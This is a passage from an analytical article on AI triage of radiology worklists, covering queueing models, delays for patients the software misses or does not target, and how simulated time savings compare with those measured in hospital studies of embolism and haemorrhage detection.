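By any of these measures, the device helps sick patients as a group. The share who wait over two hours falls from one in 14 to about one in 180, and nearly all who still wait that long are among the 5% the device missed. For the missed patients, the risk of a wait over two hours rises from 7.3% to 11%. The 95th-percentile wait for the whole group is 22 minutes, so a report that gave only that figure would largely hide the problem.

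The device can also make extremely long waits more likely for sick patients as a group, but in this example such waits are too rare to matter. For unflagged patients, the chance of a very long wait halves with each additional 43 minutes, a slower decline than under FIFO. Very few sick patients are unflagged, but beyond about 13 hours the slower decline outweighs their small number. Only one sick patient in seven million would wait longer than that. Judging by Hamburg's figures, a department with a night shift and a morning backlog would reach that point much sooner.

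The choice of measure also affects the choice of threshold. The Hamburg researchers picked the setting with the shortest average. For the stronger model from the earlier comparison of ROC curves, the share of sick patients who wait over two hours favours a lower threshold than the average does:

| False-positive rate | Sensitivity | Average minutes saved | Share of sick patients waiting over two hours |
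|---|---|---|---|
| No device | – | 0 | 7.3% |
| 1% | 70.7% | 26.8 | 2.6% |
| 11% | 95.0% | 35.8 | 0.6% |
| 50% | 99.8% | 32.0 | 0.1% |
| 90% | over 99.9% | 13.2 | 2.8% |

Raising false positives from 11% to 50% adds about four minutes to the average sick patient's wait but cuts the number waiting over two hours to about a sixth of what it was. A hospital that cares most about avoiding very long delays might accept the longer average wait. The maximum wait barely changes between the two settings, so comparing maximums would miss this benefit.

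The way studies in working hospitals group their results can hide delays for patients the AI missed. Sridharan, Png and colleagues (2026) had eight radiologists in Singapore read 1,054 chest X-rays in order of arrival and, at least four weeks later, in an order chosen by AI (*Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times*). They broke down turnaround times by the four urgency levels the AI had assigned, so an X-ray with a pneumothorax that the AI overlooked would count as less urgent or even normal, and its delay would not show up among the critical cases. In 33 of the X-rays, radiologists added findings that the AI had not flagged. The AI also helped write the reports in the second session, so the study can't separate the effect of the reading order from that of faster reporting.

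In September 2026, the review *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* still listed as an open question how to handle sick patients whom an algorithm moves down the list.

### Priority that grows with waiting

The Hamburg limit has no effect on an X-ray's priority until it moves the X-ray to the front of the queue. Queueing researchers have studied more gradual rules that raise a patient's priority during the wait.

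In an accumulating priority queue, patients collect points while they wait, and urgent patients collect them faster. The doctor always takes the patient with the most points, so someone who has waited long enough goes ahead of a more urgent patient who has just arrived. Cildoz and colleagues tested a version of this rule in a simulation of a Spanish emergency department that treats more than 140,000 patients a year. They studied three urgency classes of less critical patients, who were supposed to see a doctor for the first time within 30, 60 and 120 minutes, respectively. The goal was for no more than 5%, 10% and 20% of patients in those classes to wait longer.

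| Rule | Most urgent, over limit | Middle, over limit | Least urgent, over limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict order of urgency | 0.07% | 14% | 42% |
| Accumulating priority | 1.9% | 9.7% | 19% |
| All first consultations before any second ones | 0.08% | 1.5% | 4.9% |

Accumulating priority met all three goals by letting a few more of the most urgent patients wait too long. An optimisation program chose the rates at which waiting patients gained priority, and one minute of waiting in the most urgent class counted as much as 43 minutes in the least urgent. Seeing every new patient before any returning one did even better on these goals, but the most urgent patients then waited 90 minutes for their second consultation, compared with 51 under accumulating priority.

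*High-Priority Expected Waiting Times in the Delayed Accumulating Priority Queue* (2020) studies a queue closer to the Hamburg rule, in which low-priority patients start to collect points only after a set delay. The paper uses the conservation law to calculate how much longer high-priority patients wait as a result. An analyst could use this calculation to choose the delay without simulating each option.

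Another approach, in Yu and Scully's *Strongly Tail-Optimal Scheduling in the Light-Tailed M/G/1* (2024), aims to make very long stays less likely. They consider a single server whose service times are not prone to extreme values, which includes the exponential reading times used here. Earlier researchers had proved that no order of service can make the chance of a very long stay fall faster, as the length of stay grows, than it does under FIFO. Strictly favouring short jobs makes it fall more slowly, because newcomers keep overtaking the long jobs. Yu and Scully's rule, Boost, treats short jobs as if they had arrived somewhat earlier, then serves everyone in order of these adjusted arrival times. The chance of a very long stay falls at the same rate as under FIFO, but is up to 50% lower when job lengths vary moderately.

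The same idea could work with AI flags, although Yu and Scully favour short jobs, whereas a flag marks a scan as urgent. Suppose the worklist treats each flagged scan as if it had arrived two hours earlier. A flagged scan would then go ahead of every unflagged scan from the last two hours, which in the one-reader example is usually every unflagged scan still waiting. A missed patient could be overtaken only by flagged scans that arrive within two hours after their own. On average there are fewer than two of those, and they take about 19 minutes to read. If flagged scans always went first, a missed patient who arrives to find four hours of work waiting would wait about 44 minutes longer. The theory is less complete for departments with several radiologists. According to *DynaSPLIT* (2026), the only optimality result for several servers and service times of this kind covers Boost as traffic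 approaches saturation, and Boost performs worse at lower traffic.

Rules that reward waiting protect urgent patients less well when the department can hardly keep up. Oz, Shneer and Ziedins (2020), in *Static vs accumulating priorities in healthcare queues under heavy loads*, compare accumulating priority with fixed classes when traffic intensity is close to or above 1. In one of their examples, three classes of patients arrive equally often and collect points at rates of 3, 2 and 1. At a traffic intensity of 0.999, the formulas give the most urgent class an average stay of about 545 service times under accumulating priority, and 2.5 under fixed priority. When nearly everyone has waited a very long time, the points from waiting outweigh the difference in urgency.

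The Hamburg limit has the same weakness, since the nights with the longest backlog are also when most X-rays reach the limit. Oz and colleagues propose switching the lowest class to fixed priority when traffic gets heavy and keeping accumulating priority for the other classes. Nurses have examined the patients in an emergency department's lowest class, but the lowest class in an AI-sorted worklist contains the patients the model missed, so the switch would remove their protection when the queue is longest.

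## Urgent conditions the model does not look for

A device for large vessel occlusion, the blocked brain artery that ContaCT detects, moves flagged scans ahead of everything else on the list, including brain haemorrhages that may be just as urgent. Patients with a disease that no device is designed to detect therefore wait longer, even if the device makes no mistakes.

The formula for time saved works for any group of patients on the list. It only needs s, the share of that group that the devices flag, in place of the sensitivity:

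saving = W(FIFO) · (s − p) / (1 − p·r)

As before, p is the share of the whole list that the devices flag and r is the traffic. A group saves time if the devices flag its scans more often than average, and loses time if they flag them less often. When no device processes a group's scans, s is zero and the group's average wait grows by a fraction p/(1 − p·r). Devices that flag 1% of the list lengthen that wait by about 1%. When traffic is 0.8, devices that flag half the list lengthen it by 83%.

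### The FDA's study of several devices

Mastrianni and colleagues used this kind of calculation and a simulator to model a single radiologist who reads two types of brain scan. Of the modelled scans, 30% are CT angiograms, which use dye to show the arteries, and 70% are plain CTs, which show bleeding. They found no published figure for this split and chose it because plain CT is more common. An occlusion appears on 12.5% of the angiograms. Of the plain CTs, 21% show a subdural haemorrhage (bleeding under the brain's tough outer lining) and 5.3% a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding into the fluid-filled space around the brain).

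The demonstration uses accuracy figures averaged from the FDA summaries of 12 occlusion devices and 12 haemorrhage devices. Average sensitivity was 92.4% for occlusion and 93.6% for haemorrhage, and average specificity was 91.4% and 93.4%, respectively. Every reading takes 30 minutes on average. For the demonstration, occlusion ranks as the most urgent condition, followed by subarachnoid haemorrhage and then subdural haemorrhage.

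In the first experiment, the hospital has only an occlusion device. At every traffic level, occlusion patients saved more time than subdural patients lost. The researchers then fixed the traffic at 0.8 and varied the device's threshold. Occlusion patients saved the most time at a false-positive rate of roughly 20%, where subdural patients waited less than about 15 minutes longer than under FIFO. At the loosest thresholds, that delay grew to about 50 minutes.

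Such a badly chosen threshold would hardly affect occlusion patients. By the formula, they save 109 minutes at the average accuracy of the cleared devices and 111 minutes if the device flags every angiogram, but the subdural patients' delay rises from 7 minutes to 47. Anyone who tunes the device only on occlusion patients will miss nearly all of the harm.

The second experiment adds a device for subdural haemorrhage, which turns the subdural delay into a large saving and costs the occlusion patients little. The third adds subarachnoid patients to the list but gives them no device. With the study's inputs, the formulas give these average waits, in minutes, at a traffic of 0.8 and with preemptive reading:

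| Patients | Share of list | No device | Occlusion device only | Both devices, flags equal | Both devices, flags ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 3.8% | 120 | 11 | 18 | 13 |
| Subdural haemorrhage | 14.7% | 120 | 127 | 16 | 18 |
| Subarachnoid haemorrhage | 3.7% | 120 | 127 | 144 | 144 |
| None of these | 77.8% | 120 | 124 | 143 | 143 |

Occlusion and subarachnoid haemorrhage are about equally common on this list. With both devices, occlusion patients wait over 100 minutes less than under FIFO, while subarachnoid patients wait 24 minutes longer. The study ranks subarachnoid haemorrhage above subdural, yet nearly all subarachnoid patients now wait behind the subdural ones.

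More accurate devices would not solve this, because about three quarters of the flags are already correct. Two perfect devices would delay subarachnoid patients by 26 minutes, slightly longer than the real ones do. The real subdural device flags 6.6% of subarachnoid patients by mistake, and those patients benefit.

Mastrianni and colleagues found that if the subdural device's threshold is loosened enough, subarachnoid patients save time instead of being delayed, because the device flags so many of them by accident. According to the formula, this change happens at a false-positive rate of about 46%. At that rate, the device flags more than half of all plain CTs, and occlusion patients wait about 14 minutes longer than at the usual threshold. Similarly, in the fourth experiment, which had nine diseases, four devices and randomly chosen inputs, patients with one of the untargeted diseases saved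 a little time because two devices with many false alarms processed the same kind of image.

The 24-minute delay depends heavily on the inputs. It falls to under 6 minutes at a traffic of 0.5 and rises to 56 minutes at 0.9. The 30-minute reading time is also long compared with the 6 to 12 minutes the Chicago researchers estimated for the exams there. With 10-minute readings and the same traffic, the delay would be 8 minutes. With two radiologists sharing twice as many scans, it would be about 11 minutes instead of 24.

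The study reports only average waits. In the same example, about 7% of subarachnoid patients wait more than six hours under FIFO, compared with about 11% when the two devices are used. A maximum waiting time like the one in the Hamburg simulation would protect some of them.

Mastrianni and colleagues conclude that an assessment of a triage device should include patients outside its target group. Multi-QuCAD can do this for a single new device if the user runs it with and without that device. The model's main measure, according to the FDA, is the change in wait for patients who have a disease. In the example, the 78% of patients with none of the three conditions also wait 23 minutes longer. Some of them may have another urgent condition that the model leaves out.

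### Equal flags or ranked flags

The last two columns of the table correspond to two ways of combining devices. In the protocol Mastrianni and colleagues call priority, every flagged scan joins one fast queue in order of arrival, whichever device flagged it. In the hierarchical protocol, the hospital ranks the diseases, and the radiologist reads all scans flagged for the most urgent disease first. If two devices flag the same scan, it takes the higher of the two ranks.

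Ranking the flags saves occlusion patients another 5 minutes and delays subdural patients by less than 2. The delay per patient is smaller because the subdural device produces three times as many flags, so the delay is spread over more patients. Ranking makes almost no difference to subarachnoid patients, who wait behind both groups either way.

Ranking a disease high helps its patients only if the device flags them. If the hospital set the occlusion threshold so high that the device flagged nobody, occlusion patients would wait about 24 minutes longer than under FIFO, even though their disease ranked first. In the simulations, subdural patients also saved more time than occlusion patients at strict occlusion thresholds, under both protocols.

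Whether the radiologist interrupts a reading matters more than how the flags are ranked. If the radiologist finishes the current scan first, every saving and delay shrinks by a fifth at this level of traffic, as it does with a single device, so the subarachnoid delay falls from 24 minutes to about 20. But even with ranked flags, a flagged occlusion scan then waits 25 minutes instead of 1.4. That added wait is far longer than what ranking could save.

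The hospital also has to rank the conditions, and the study's order is hypothetical. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* lists how to order several suspected conditions as an open question. The Singapore hospital where Sridharan and colleagues worked sorted chest X-rays into four levels. Pneumothorax and free air in the abdomen were critical, five findings such as fluid around the lung were urgent, three were non-urgent, and X-rays with none of the ten were normal. The software does not look for bone lesions, so radiologists had to add them to the report by hand. An X-ray with a bone lesion and no other abnormality would therefore count as normal and go to the end of the list.

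### What a real haemorrhage device flags

The study's subdural device is a simplification. The FDA summaries do not break accuracy down by type of bleeding, so Mastrianni and colleagues used the overall haemorrhage figures for subdural bleeding and assumed that the device does not check for subarachnoid bleeding, although commercial products usually check for both.

Seyam, Weikert and colleagues (2022), in *Utilization of Artificial Intelligence–based Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection on Emergent Noncontrast CT Images*, tested Aidoc's haemorrhage software on 3,017 emergency head CTs at a university hospital. It found 87.2% of all haemorrhages, but only 74 of 107 subdural (69.2%) and 36 of 45 subarachnoid (80%). Older bleeds partly explain the subdural result, since the software found only 9 of 27 chronic subdural haemorrhages. The missed subarachnoid haemorrhages were all in the grooves of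 the brain's surface, a kind not caused by a burst aneurysm.

With these detection rates and the software's specificity of 93.9%, the formula gives a saving of 84 minutes for subarachnoid patients instead of a delay of 24, and a saving of 69 minutes for subdural patients instead of 104. The third experiment is therefore a poor forecast for subarachnoid haemorrhage in a hospital with a general haemorrhage device. It better illustrates what happens to any urgent condition that the installed devices don't cover, including every haemorrhage in a hospital with only an occlusion device.

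Seyam and colleagues found that of the real software's 157 false alarms, 24 were tumours and 37 were defects left by surgery or stroke. This also gives reason to doubt the assumption that a device's errors are independent of the patient's other conditions. Mastrianni and colleagues give subarachnoid patients the same chance of a false alarm from the subdural device as healthy patients. If false alarms are more common in abnormal brains, as these findings suggest they may be, the delay would be shorter for untargeted diseases that look like the target, but not for those that look nothing like a haemorrhage. In the simulated example, patients with an untargeted disease would lose no time if the device mistakenly flagged about 24% of them.

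### Measured waits of unflagged patients

Hospital data on these delays are scarce. The closest measurement is in *Artificial Intelligence Reduces Turnaround Time For Interpretation of CT Angiograms* (Batra, Xi and Peshock, 2023), which studied 1,751 CT scans of the lung arteries at a university hospital before and after it installed Aidoc's software for detecting blood clots. Routine scans waited 59 minutes on average before the installation. Afterward, those the software flagged waited 13 minutes, and those that kept their place in the queue waited 68 minutes. The 9-minute increase was not statistically significant.

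Even if the increase was real, the software probably caused little of it. At a traffic of 0.8, the formula produces a 15% longer wait only if the devices flag about 14% of the worklist. In Chicago, lung CTs made up about 2% of exams, and most showed no clot. A busier department after the installation is a more likely explanation. The study also compared lung CTs only with each other, so its results don't cover patients with other conditions on the same list.

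Before the hospital used the software, staff sorted scans by the doctor's label (stat, urgent or routine), whereas the FDA group's brain experiments start from plain FIFO. The labels protect patients with a disease the software does not look for if their doctor suspects something serious. That protection is weaker when the software moves flagged scans to the top of the list, as it did here, because a flagged routine scan may then be read before an unflagged stat one.

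Comparing flagged with unflagged scans after installation does not isolate the delay to unflagged scans. Ginat (2021), in *Implementation of Machine Learning Software on the Radiology Worklist*, found that outpatients' head CTs waited 70 minutes on average if the software had flagged them and 674 minutes if it had not. Without waits from before the installation, we cannot divide the 604-minute gap into time saved for flagged patients and time lost by the others. In the example with two devices and equal flags, flagged scans wait 7 minutes and unflagged ones 154. Of that 147-minute gap, 113 minutes are time saved on flagged scans and 34 are delay to unflagged ones.

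Delays to other patients can disappear if the AI also speeds up the reading. In Singapore, the average turnaround fell even for X-rays that the AI labelled normal, from 826 minutes to 88, measured from the start of the reading session. Reordering the list could not have shortened the turnaround for every group, but the AI also helped draft reports, and the median time to read and report an X-ray fell from 2 minutes to 32 seconds.

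A trial that switches the reordering on and off could measure the delay much more reliably. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* reports a trial of this kind, LungIMPACT, with 93,326 chest X-rays requested in primary care. The AI was available throughout, and the researchers randomised by day whether it prioritised the X-rays. Comparing the reporting times of unflagged X-rays on the two kinds of day would show how much prioritising the flagged ones delayed them. The trial's primary outcomes were the times to a CT scan and to a diagnosis of lung cancer.

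## Whether simulated savings match those measured in hospitals

Queueing models predict that a triage device saves a lot of time in a busy department and almost none in a quiet one. Several hospitals have timed their reports before and after installing such a device, usually one that looks for pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lungs), and for years their results conflicted. *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time*, by researchers at the FDA and the University of Chicago, lists five of these studies and uses the FDA's queueing model to try to explain the conflict.

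### Embolism studies from 2021 to 2024

*Deep learning-based automated detection of pulmonary embolism on CT pulmonary angiograms* (Schmuelling et al., 2021) analysed 1,808 lung CTs from an emergency department. In January 2019 the hospital introduced an electronic system for notifying its emergency doctors, and in October it introduced the AI. Neither significantly shortened any of the times the researchers measured. Reports came about 7 minutes sooner with the AI, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.911).

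Two years later, Batra and colleagues reported a saving. In 2,501 lung CTs, the average turnaround for scans with an embolism fell from 59.9 to 47.6 minutes, according to Medical Xpress (2023). The result only just reached statistical significance, since the confidence interval in the abstract, which Aidoc reproduces, runs from 0.6 to 26 minutes. In the same year, Rothenberg and colleagues at the University of Alabama at Birmingham measured a fall from 52.1 to 44.0 minutes that was not significant. (AuntMinnie's *How effective is AI for detecting PE on CTPA studies?* gives the first figure as 51.1.)

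The other two studies looked at incidental embolisms, which show up on CT scans done for another reason. *Artificial Intelligence Tool for Detection and Worklist Prioritization Reduces Time to Diagnosis* (Topff, Ranschaert and colleagues, 2023) reports that the median turnaround at a cancer centre with a backlog of unreported scans fell from more than five days to two and a half hours. A 2024 study by Savage and colleagues, summarised in *Diagnostic Imaging*, found no significant change overall.

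| Researchers | Scans | Turnaround before (minutes) | Turnaround after (minutes) | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schmuelling, 2021 | Lung CTs, emergency department | – | 7 shorter | No |
| Batra, 2023 | Lung CTs | 59.9 | 47.6 | Yes |
| Rothenberg, 2023 | Lung CTs | 52.1 | 44.0 | No |
| Topff, 2023 | Incidental embolisms, cancer centre (medians) | 7,772 | 148 | Yes |
| Savage, 2024 | Incidental embolisms, general | 78.3 | 64.6 | No |

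Much of the conflict comes from how long scans waited before the AI was introduced. In Birmingham, the average scan with an embolism waited 21.5 minutes and then took another 27.7 to interpret, so even a perfect device could have saved at most 21.5 minutes on average. At the cancer centre, 97% of the scans were of outpatients, and the median scan with an embolism waited 7,714 minutes before anyone opened it.

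The queueing model also predicts that a device that flags only a small part of the worklist should cut the wait by a percentage close to its sensitivity, which is about 90% for these products. At the cancer centre, the median wait fell by 99%. But in Birmingham the average wait fell by only 47%, to 11.3 minutes, and in Batra's study by 36%, from 33.4 to 21.4 minutes. The model assumes that scans were previously read in order of arrival and that radiologists open a flagged scan at once. But the hospital in Batra's study already sorted scans by urgency, and Birmingham's AI software was not integrated with the worklist.

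### The Chicago study

The Chicago researchers had 11,252 lung CTs, 4,694 from the 23 months before the hospital installed Aidoc's device and 6,558 from the 29 months after. An embolism showed on 623 of the earlier scans and 1,060 of the later ones. The researchers measured turnaround from the end of the scan to the first preliminary report, which was often by a resident. They separated work hours (weekdays from 8 am to 5 pm) from nights, weekends and holidays, because scans arrived about 50% faster in work hours.

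They then ran QuCAD, the FDA's simulator, with arrival rates and reading times from the hospital's records, the device's published accuracy and three radiologists. These are the results for embolism patients, in minutes:

| | Before | After | Measured saving | Predicted saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work hours, mean | 68.9 | 46.7 | 22.2 (95% CI 5.9 to 38.6) | 29.6 (23.2 to 38.1) |
| Work hours, median | 35.4 | 22.4 | 13.0 | – |
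| Work hours, 97.5th percentile | 425 | 199 | 226 | – |
| Off-hours, mean | 44.8 | 42.0 | 2.8 (95% CI −11.1 to 16.7) | 2.1 (1.8 to 2.6) |
| Off-hours, median | 24.7 | 26.0 | −1.3 | – |
| Off-hours, 97.5th percentile | 175 | 186 | −11 | – |

The measured saving was significant during work hours (p = 0.004) but not during off-hours, and both predictions fell within the measured confidence intervals. The researchers concluded that differences in workload and staffing could explain why earlier studies disagreed.

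The longest turnarounds in work hours also became much shorter. Before the AI, one embolism patient in 40 waited more than seven hours for a report. Afterwards, this threshold, the 97.5th percentile, was a little over three hours. In off-hours it rose slightly. The paper gives no confidence intervals for these percentiles, and they rest on few patients, since only about 16 of the 623 embolism patients from before the AI had turnarounds beyond the percentile for their time of day.

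### How strong the agreement is

The measured saving could be anywhere between 6 and 39 minutes, so a simulation can easily agree with it. With three radiologists, the queueing formula gives a saving in that interval for any traffic intensity between about 0.80 and 0.96. In off-hours the interval includes zero, so even a model in which the device had no effect would have matched the measurement.

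The number of radiologists, which the department could only estimate at three or four, matters even more. With the study's other inputs, the formula gives these savings for embolism patients, in minutes:

| Radiologists | Work hours | Off-hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Queue grows without limit | 80 |
| 3 | 32 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 2.1 | 0.4 |
| Measured | 22.2 | 2.8 |

The model matched both measurements only when it assumed three radiologists. That number was within the range the department suggested, so the match is some evidence for the model. But the researchers did not independently count the radiologists, and the number on duty probably differs between a Tuesday morning and a Sunday night.

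The prediction for work hours also depends on an average day that may be rare. At the model's traffic intensity of about 0.95, three radiologists can just keep up with a scan every 2.17 minutes, but the queue becomes unstable if scans arrive every 2.06 minutes or faster. If the daily averages followed the researchers' fitted normal distribution, three radiologists could not have kept up on about four working days in ten. On a quiet day, with a scan every 2.72 minutes, the formula gives a saving of only 4 minutes. A real department probably finds extra help on its worst days, which would reduce the saving when the predicted saving is largest.

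Even within the simulation, savings varied widely at this traffic level. Each of the 100 runs covered 100,000 patients, or about 400 working days of scans, and the middle 95% of runs gave savings from 23.2 to 38.1 minutes. A hospital that behaved exactly like the model could therefore measure its savings for a year and a half and get a result several minutes away from the true average.

A harder test is to compare the turnaround times themselves rather than the savings. The paper doesn't do this, but its inputs are enough to calculate them. Adding the 12.1 minutes that a scan with an embolism takes to read gives the following turnaround times, in minutes:

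| Embolism patients | Mean, measured | Mean, model | 97.5th percentile, measured | 97.5th percentile, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work hours, before | 68.9 | 48 | 425 | 155 |
| Work hours, after | 46.7 | 15 | 199 | 68 |
| Off-hours, before | 44.8 | 14 | 175 | 48 |
| Off-hours, after | 42.0 | 12 | 186 | 45 |

The hospital's average turnaround is 21 minutes longer than the model's in the first row and about 30 minutes longer in the other three. The hospital's figure therefore seems to include roughly half an hour unrelated to the queue in the model. Some of it could be delay before the images reach the worklist, or interruptions while a resident writes the report. The researchers may also have raised the hospital's average by dropping scans with impossible timestamps, which were probably among the fastest. If this extra time is the same before and after the AI is introduced, it cancels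 out of the saving, so the savings can agree even when the turnaround times don't.

The longest turnarounds don't cancel in this way. The measured 97.5th percentiles are about three to four times the model's, which has no shift changes, understaffed nights or morning backlogs. The Chicago data therefore give some support for using the model to predict average savings, but none for using it to predict the worst delays.

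The study also has the usual weakness of a before-and-after comparison. If the two periods ran back to back, the second began around December 2019 and included two years of the pandemic. Outpatients fell from 11% to 7% of the scans, and the share of scans with an embolism rose from 13% to 16%. The researchers considered these differences small. They report turnaround only for scans with an embolism, so the same figures could appear if the department had become faster at everything. The lack of a saving in off-hours makes that less likely, though staffing could have changed only in the daytime. Topff and colleagues handled this better by comparing scans with and without an embolism within each period, then comparing those differences between periods.

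### Flags that radiologists miss or leave for later

In a simulator, a flagged scan moves to the front of the queue and somebody reads it next. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026), a review, notes that most studies test algorithms in isolation rather than studying how radiologists use them, so there is little evidence about what happens after a flag appears. The best evidence concerns the form of the alert.

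O'Neill and colleagues at the University of Texas Southwestern Medical Center tried two ways of using a program that looks for bleeding on head CTs. Pop-up notifications had no effect on waits, but moving flagged scans up the worklist cut the average wait from 15.75 to 12.01 minutes, according to Health Imaging's *AI tells radiologists which CTs to read next*. The study covered only one type of scan, in normal working hours. A systematic review of 38 studies by Momin and colleagues, summarised in *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*, found a similar pattern. Software that reordered the worklist cut turnaround by 43.7%, while passive notifications cut it by 7.6%. The studies came from different hospitals, so some of that difference may reflect where each kind of software was used.

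Several of the disappointing results come from passive software. The Birmingham software was not integrated with the worklist. Savage and colleagues studied 9,954 head CTs with software that announced suspected bleeding in a pop-up window, which was also separate from the worklist, according to Diagnostic Imaging. Radiology Business' *AI triage system fails to improve radiologist performance or turnaround times* reports no gain from that software.

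An analyst can represent ignored flags in the queueing formula by lowering both the sensitivity and the share of scans flagged. In the example with one radiologist who is busy 80% of the time, the device saves sick patients 36 minutes if the radiologist acts on every flag and 16 minutes if the radiologist acts on half of them. The radiologist would have to act on only about one flag in five to match the gap between notifications and reordering in the systematic review. False alarms may lead radiologists to act on fewer flags over time, and El Rai and colleagues list alert fatigue among the practical problems of AI prioritisation.

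Even when the software marks flagged scans in the worklist, radiologists may not open them straight away. At the cancer centre, flagged scans with an embolism waited a median of 62 minutes, and five of the 34 waited six hours or more. The device flagged only about 1% of scans, and a reading took a median of 16 minutes. If radiologists had always read flagged scans first, each would have waited little longer than it took to finish the current reading. Some of the flags probably came late in the day, when fewer radiologists were at work.

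Software can also fail to process a scan. When Topff and colleagues ran the device on archived scans, 0.8% failed. In live use, 7.3% (315 scans) failed, and two of those showed an embolism. The usual simulators assume that the device analyses every scan it is meant to, but a user can allow for failures by entering a lower sensitivity. A 7.3% failure rate would lower a sensitivity of 92% to about 85%.

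### Triage that was there already

Most simulations compare the AI with reading in order of arrival. Hospitals often already prioritize urgent cases in some way, even if only through a doctor's label on the request or a phone call to the reading room. These labels are unreliable, as Baltruschat and colleagues point out, but even unreliable labels can take away much of the AI's benefit.

Suppose doctors in the one-radiologist example mark 30% of scans as urgent, including 70% of the scans that show the disease, and the radiologist reads those first. Without any AI, sick patients then wait 19 minutes on average instead of 40. If the device's flags rank above the doctors' labels, and it misses labelled and unlabelled cases equally often, adding it cuts the wait to 3 minutes. The device therefore saves 16 minutes instead of 36. Almost all of the benefit goes to sick patients whose scans the doctors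 had not marked as urgent. They save 51 minutes on average, and the other sick patients save 1.

Batra and colleagues measured a similar pattern. During regular hours, the wait for routine scans that showed an embolism fell from 43.7 to 15.3 minutes, but Medical Xpress reports no such reduction for scans marked urgent or stat. Ginat found that waits were significantly shorter for flagged head CTs of inpatients and outpatients, but the reduction for emergency scans was not significant.

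A Yale study that Michelle Li presented in April 2026 is a more extreme case. According to AuntMinnie's *ARRS* (2026), the researchers compared 484 emergency patients with serious embolisms before and after the hospital introduced an AI that alerted radiologists with a pop-up message in their worklist. Turnaround averaged just over an hour in both periods (p = 0.81). It may not have changed because doctors already had good reason to press for quick reports on these sicker patients, or because a pop-up is the weaker kind of alert. The study can't distinguish between these explanations.

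Yale's reports took about half an hour on the day shift and about two hours at night. In Chicago, reports were slower in work hours than in off-hours, and triage helped most during the day. Other hospitals can't assume the same pattern and need to know when their own queues are long. Li suggested that AI might help more in hospitals with fewer staff or in outpatient care.

Nearly all the available studies compare one period with another at a single site, so they can't show how much of the variation between hospitals comes from existing triage. El Rai and colleagues searched the literature up to March 2026 and found no prospective randomised evaluation of AI prioritisation at several sites. The LungIMPACT trial, which switched the prioritisation of chest X-rays on and off by day, has a stronger design than the before-and-after studies.

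### Changes in reading time

*Deep learning for distinguishing normal versus abnormal chest radiographs* presents a simulation in which sorting X-rays by their probability of being abnormal shortens the average turnaround for abnormal ones by 8% to 29%. Like the other simulations, this one assumes that reordering the X-rays does not change how long each one takes to review. In hospitals, reading times have increased in some cases and decreased in others.

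In Batra's study, the average interpretation time stayed about the same, at 26.5 minutes before the AI and 26.3 after. In Birmingham, the average for scans with an embolism rose from 27.7 to 31.9 minutes (p = 0.06). If that increase is real, it cancelled about 4 of the 10 minutes saved by the shorter wait, which would help explain why turnaround did not change significantly.

In Savage and colleagues' study of incidental embolisms, the average turnaround in the emergency department fell from 73.6 to 48.4 minutes, a significant change. Interpretation time fell by the same 25.2 minutes, from 59.2 to 34, so the whole saving came after somebody had opened the scan. The researchers thought that the AI prompted emergency radiologists to review residents' interpretations sooner, according to Diagnostic Imaging. At a teaching hospital, a scan can wait twice, once for the resident and again for the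 senior radiologist who checks the resident's work. The triage simulators model only one queue, so they would not capture this saving.

The Birmingham figures also depend on whether residents were involved. Hall (2023), in *Study Shows Mixed Results with AI Software for PE Detection*, reports that turnaround was 53.7 minutes without the AI and 45 with it, but 40.8 and 39.6 after the researchers excluded cases involving residents. Any reduction from the AI therefore came mostly in cases with a resident.

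The models also assume that the radiologist finds the disease when reading the scan. At the cancer centre, radiologists missed 47 of 105 incidental embolisms in the two periods without AI. They missed one of 38 with the AI software, which showed a heat map of the suspected clot. An overlooked embolism has no time to diagnosis, so a simulator that measures only time would leave out the reduction in missed embolisms, which may have been the larger benefit.

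Comparing the AI's speed with a radiologist's is a poor substitute for these measurements. *Diagnostic Accuracy and Time Efficiency of Artificial Intelligence for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* reports that an AI interpreted emergency brain CTs about 59 minutes faster than radiologists did. After a triage device produces a result, a radiologist still has to open the scan, so patients would save those 59 minutes only if doctors treated them based on the AI's result alone.

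### Triage and drafted reports in Singapore

The Singapore study by Sridharan and colleagues, published in August 2026, reported the largest change in reading time. In the second of its two sessions, the AI sorted the X-rays by urgency and also drafted the reports, with each suspected finding as a tag that the radiologist could accept or reject. Average turnaround fell from 876 to 82 minutes for all 1,054 X-rays, and from 711 to 42 minutes for the 28 critical ones. The study was not designed to separate the effects of sorting and drafting, but its figures allow a rough estimate.

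Reordering alone hardly changes the average turnaround. The AI's order should if anything have lengthened it slightly, because it left the normal X-rays, which were the quickest to read, until last. So almost none of the overall fall from 876 to 82 minutes can come from triage. The effect of triage can be seen within the second session, where critical X-rays averaged 42 minutes. In random order they would have averaged about 82 minutes like the rest, so sorting roughly halved their turnaround, saving about 40 minutes. The other 630 minutes of the fall for critical X-rays came from the second session being much shorter. Sorting the list in the slow first session would presumably have saved hundreds of minutes, so the halving is a more useful result than the 40 minutes, though even the halving is uncertain with only 28 critical X-rays.

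The shorter session is harder to interpret. The average time to read and report an X-ray fell by 77%, which would have cut the average turnaround from 876 minutes to about 200 if the radiologists had worked without gaps in both sessions. Faster reading would not explain the rest of the fall, from about 200 minutes to 82. The radiologists worked through live worklists during routine practice in the first session and read a saved set of the same X-rays in the second. Different computer systems timed the two sessions. Sridharan and colleagues also suggest that assigning the X-rays directly to radiologists removed some administrative delay.

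Even the 77% may overestimate the drafting tool's effect in ordinary use. All eight radiologists read without the AI first and with it second, so anything they still remembered about the X-rays after the four-week gap favoured the AI. They also had to use the tool, whereas in practice they could choose whether to. In the Gangneung test, where the AI didn't draft anything, reading times for non-emergency scans fell by only about 5%.

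Radiologists took a median of 12 seconds to read and report a normal X-ray with the AI, compared with 2 minutes without it. The researchers did not test whether accuracy fell, but radiologists removed at least one of the AI's suggested findings in 47% of cases, which suggests they were checking its work, at least on X-rays where it suggested something.

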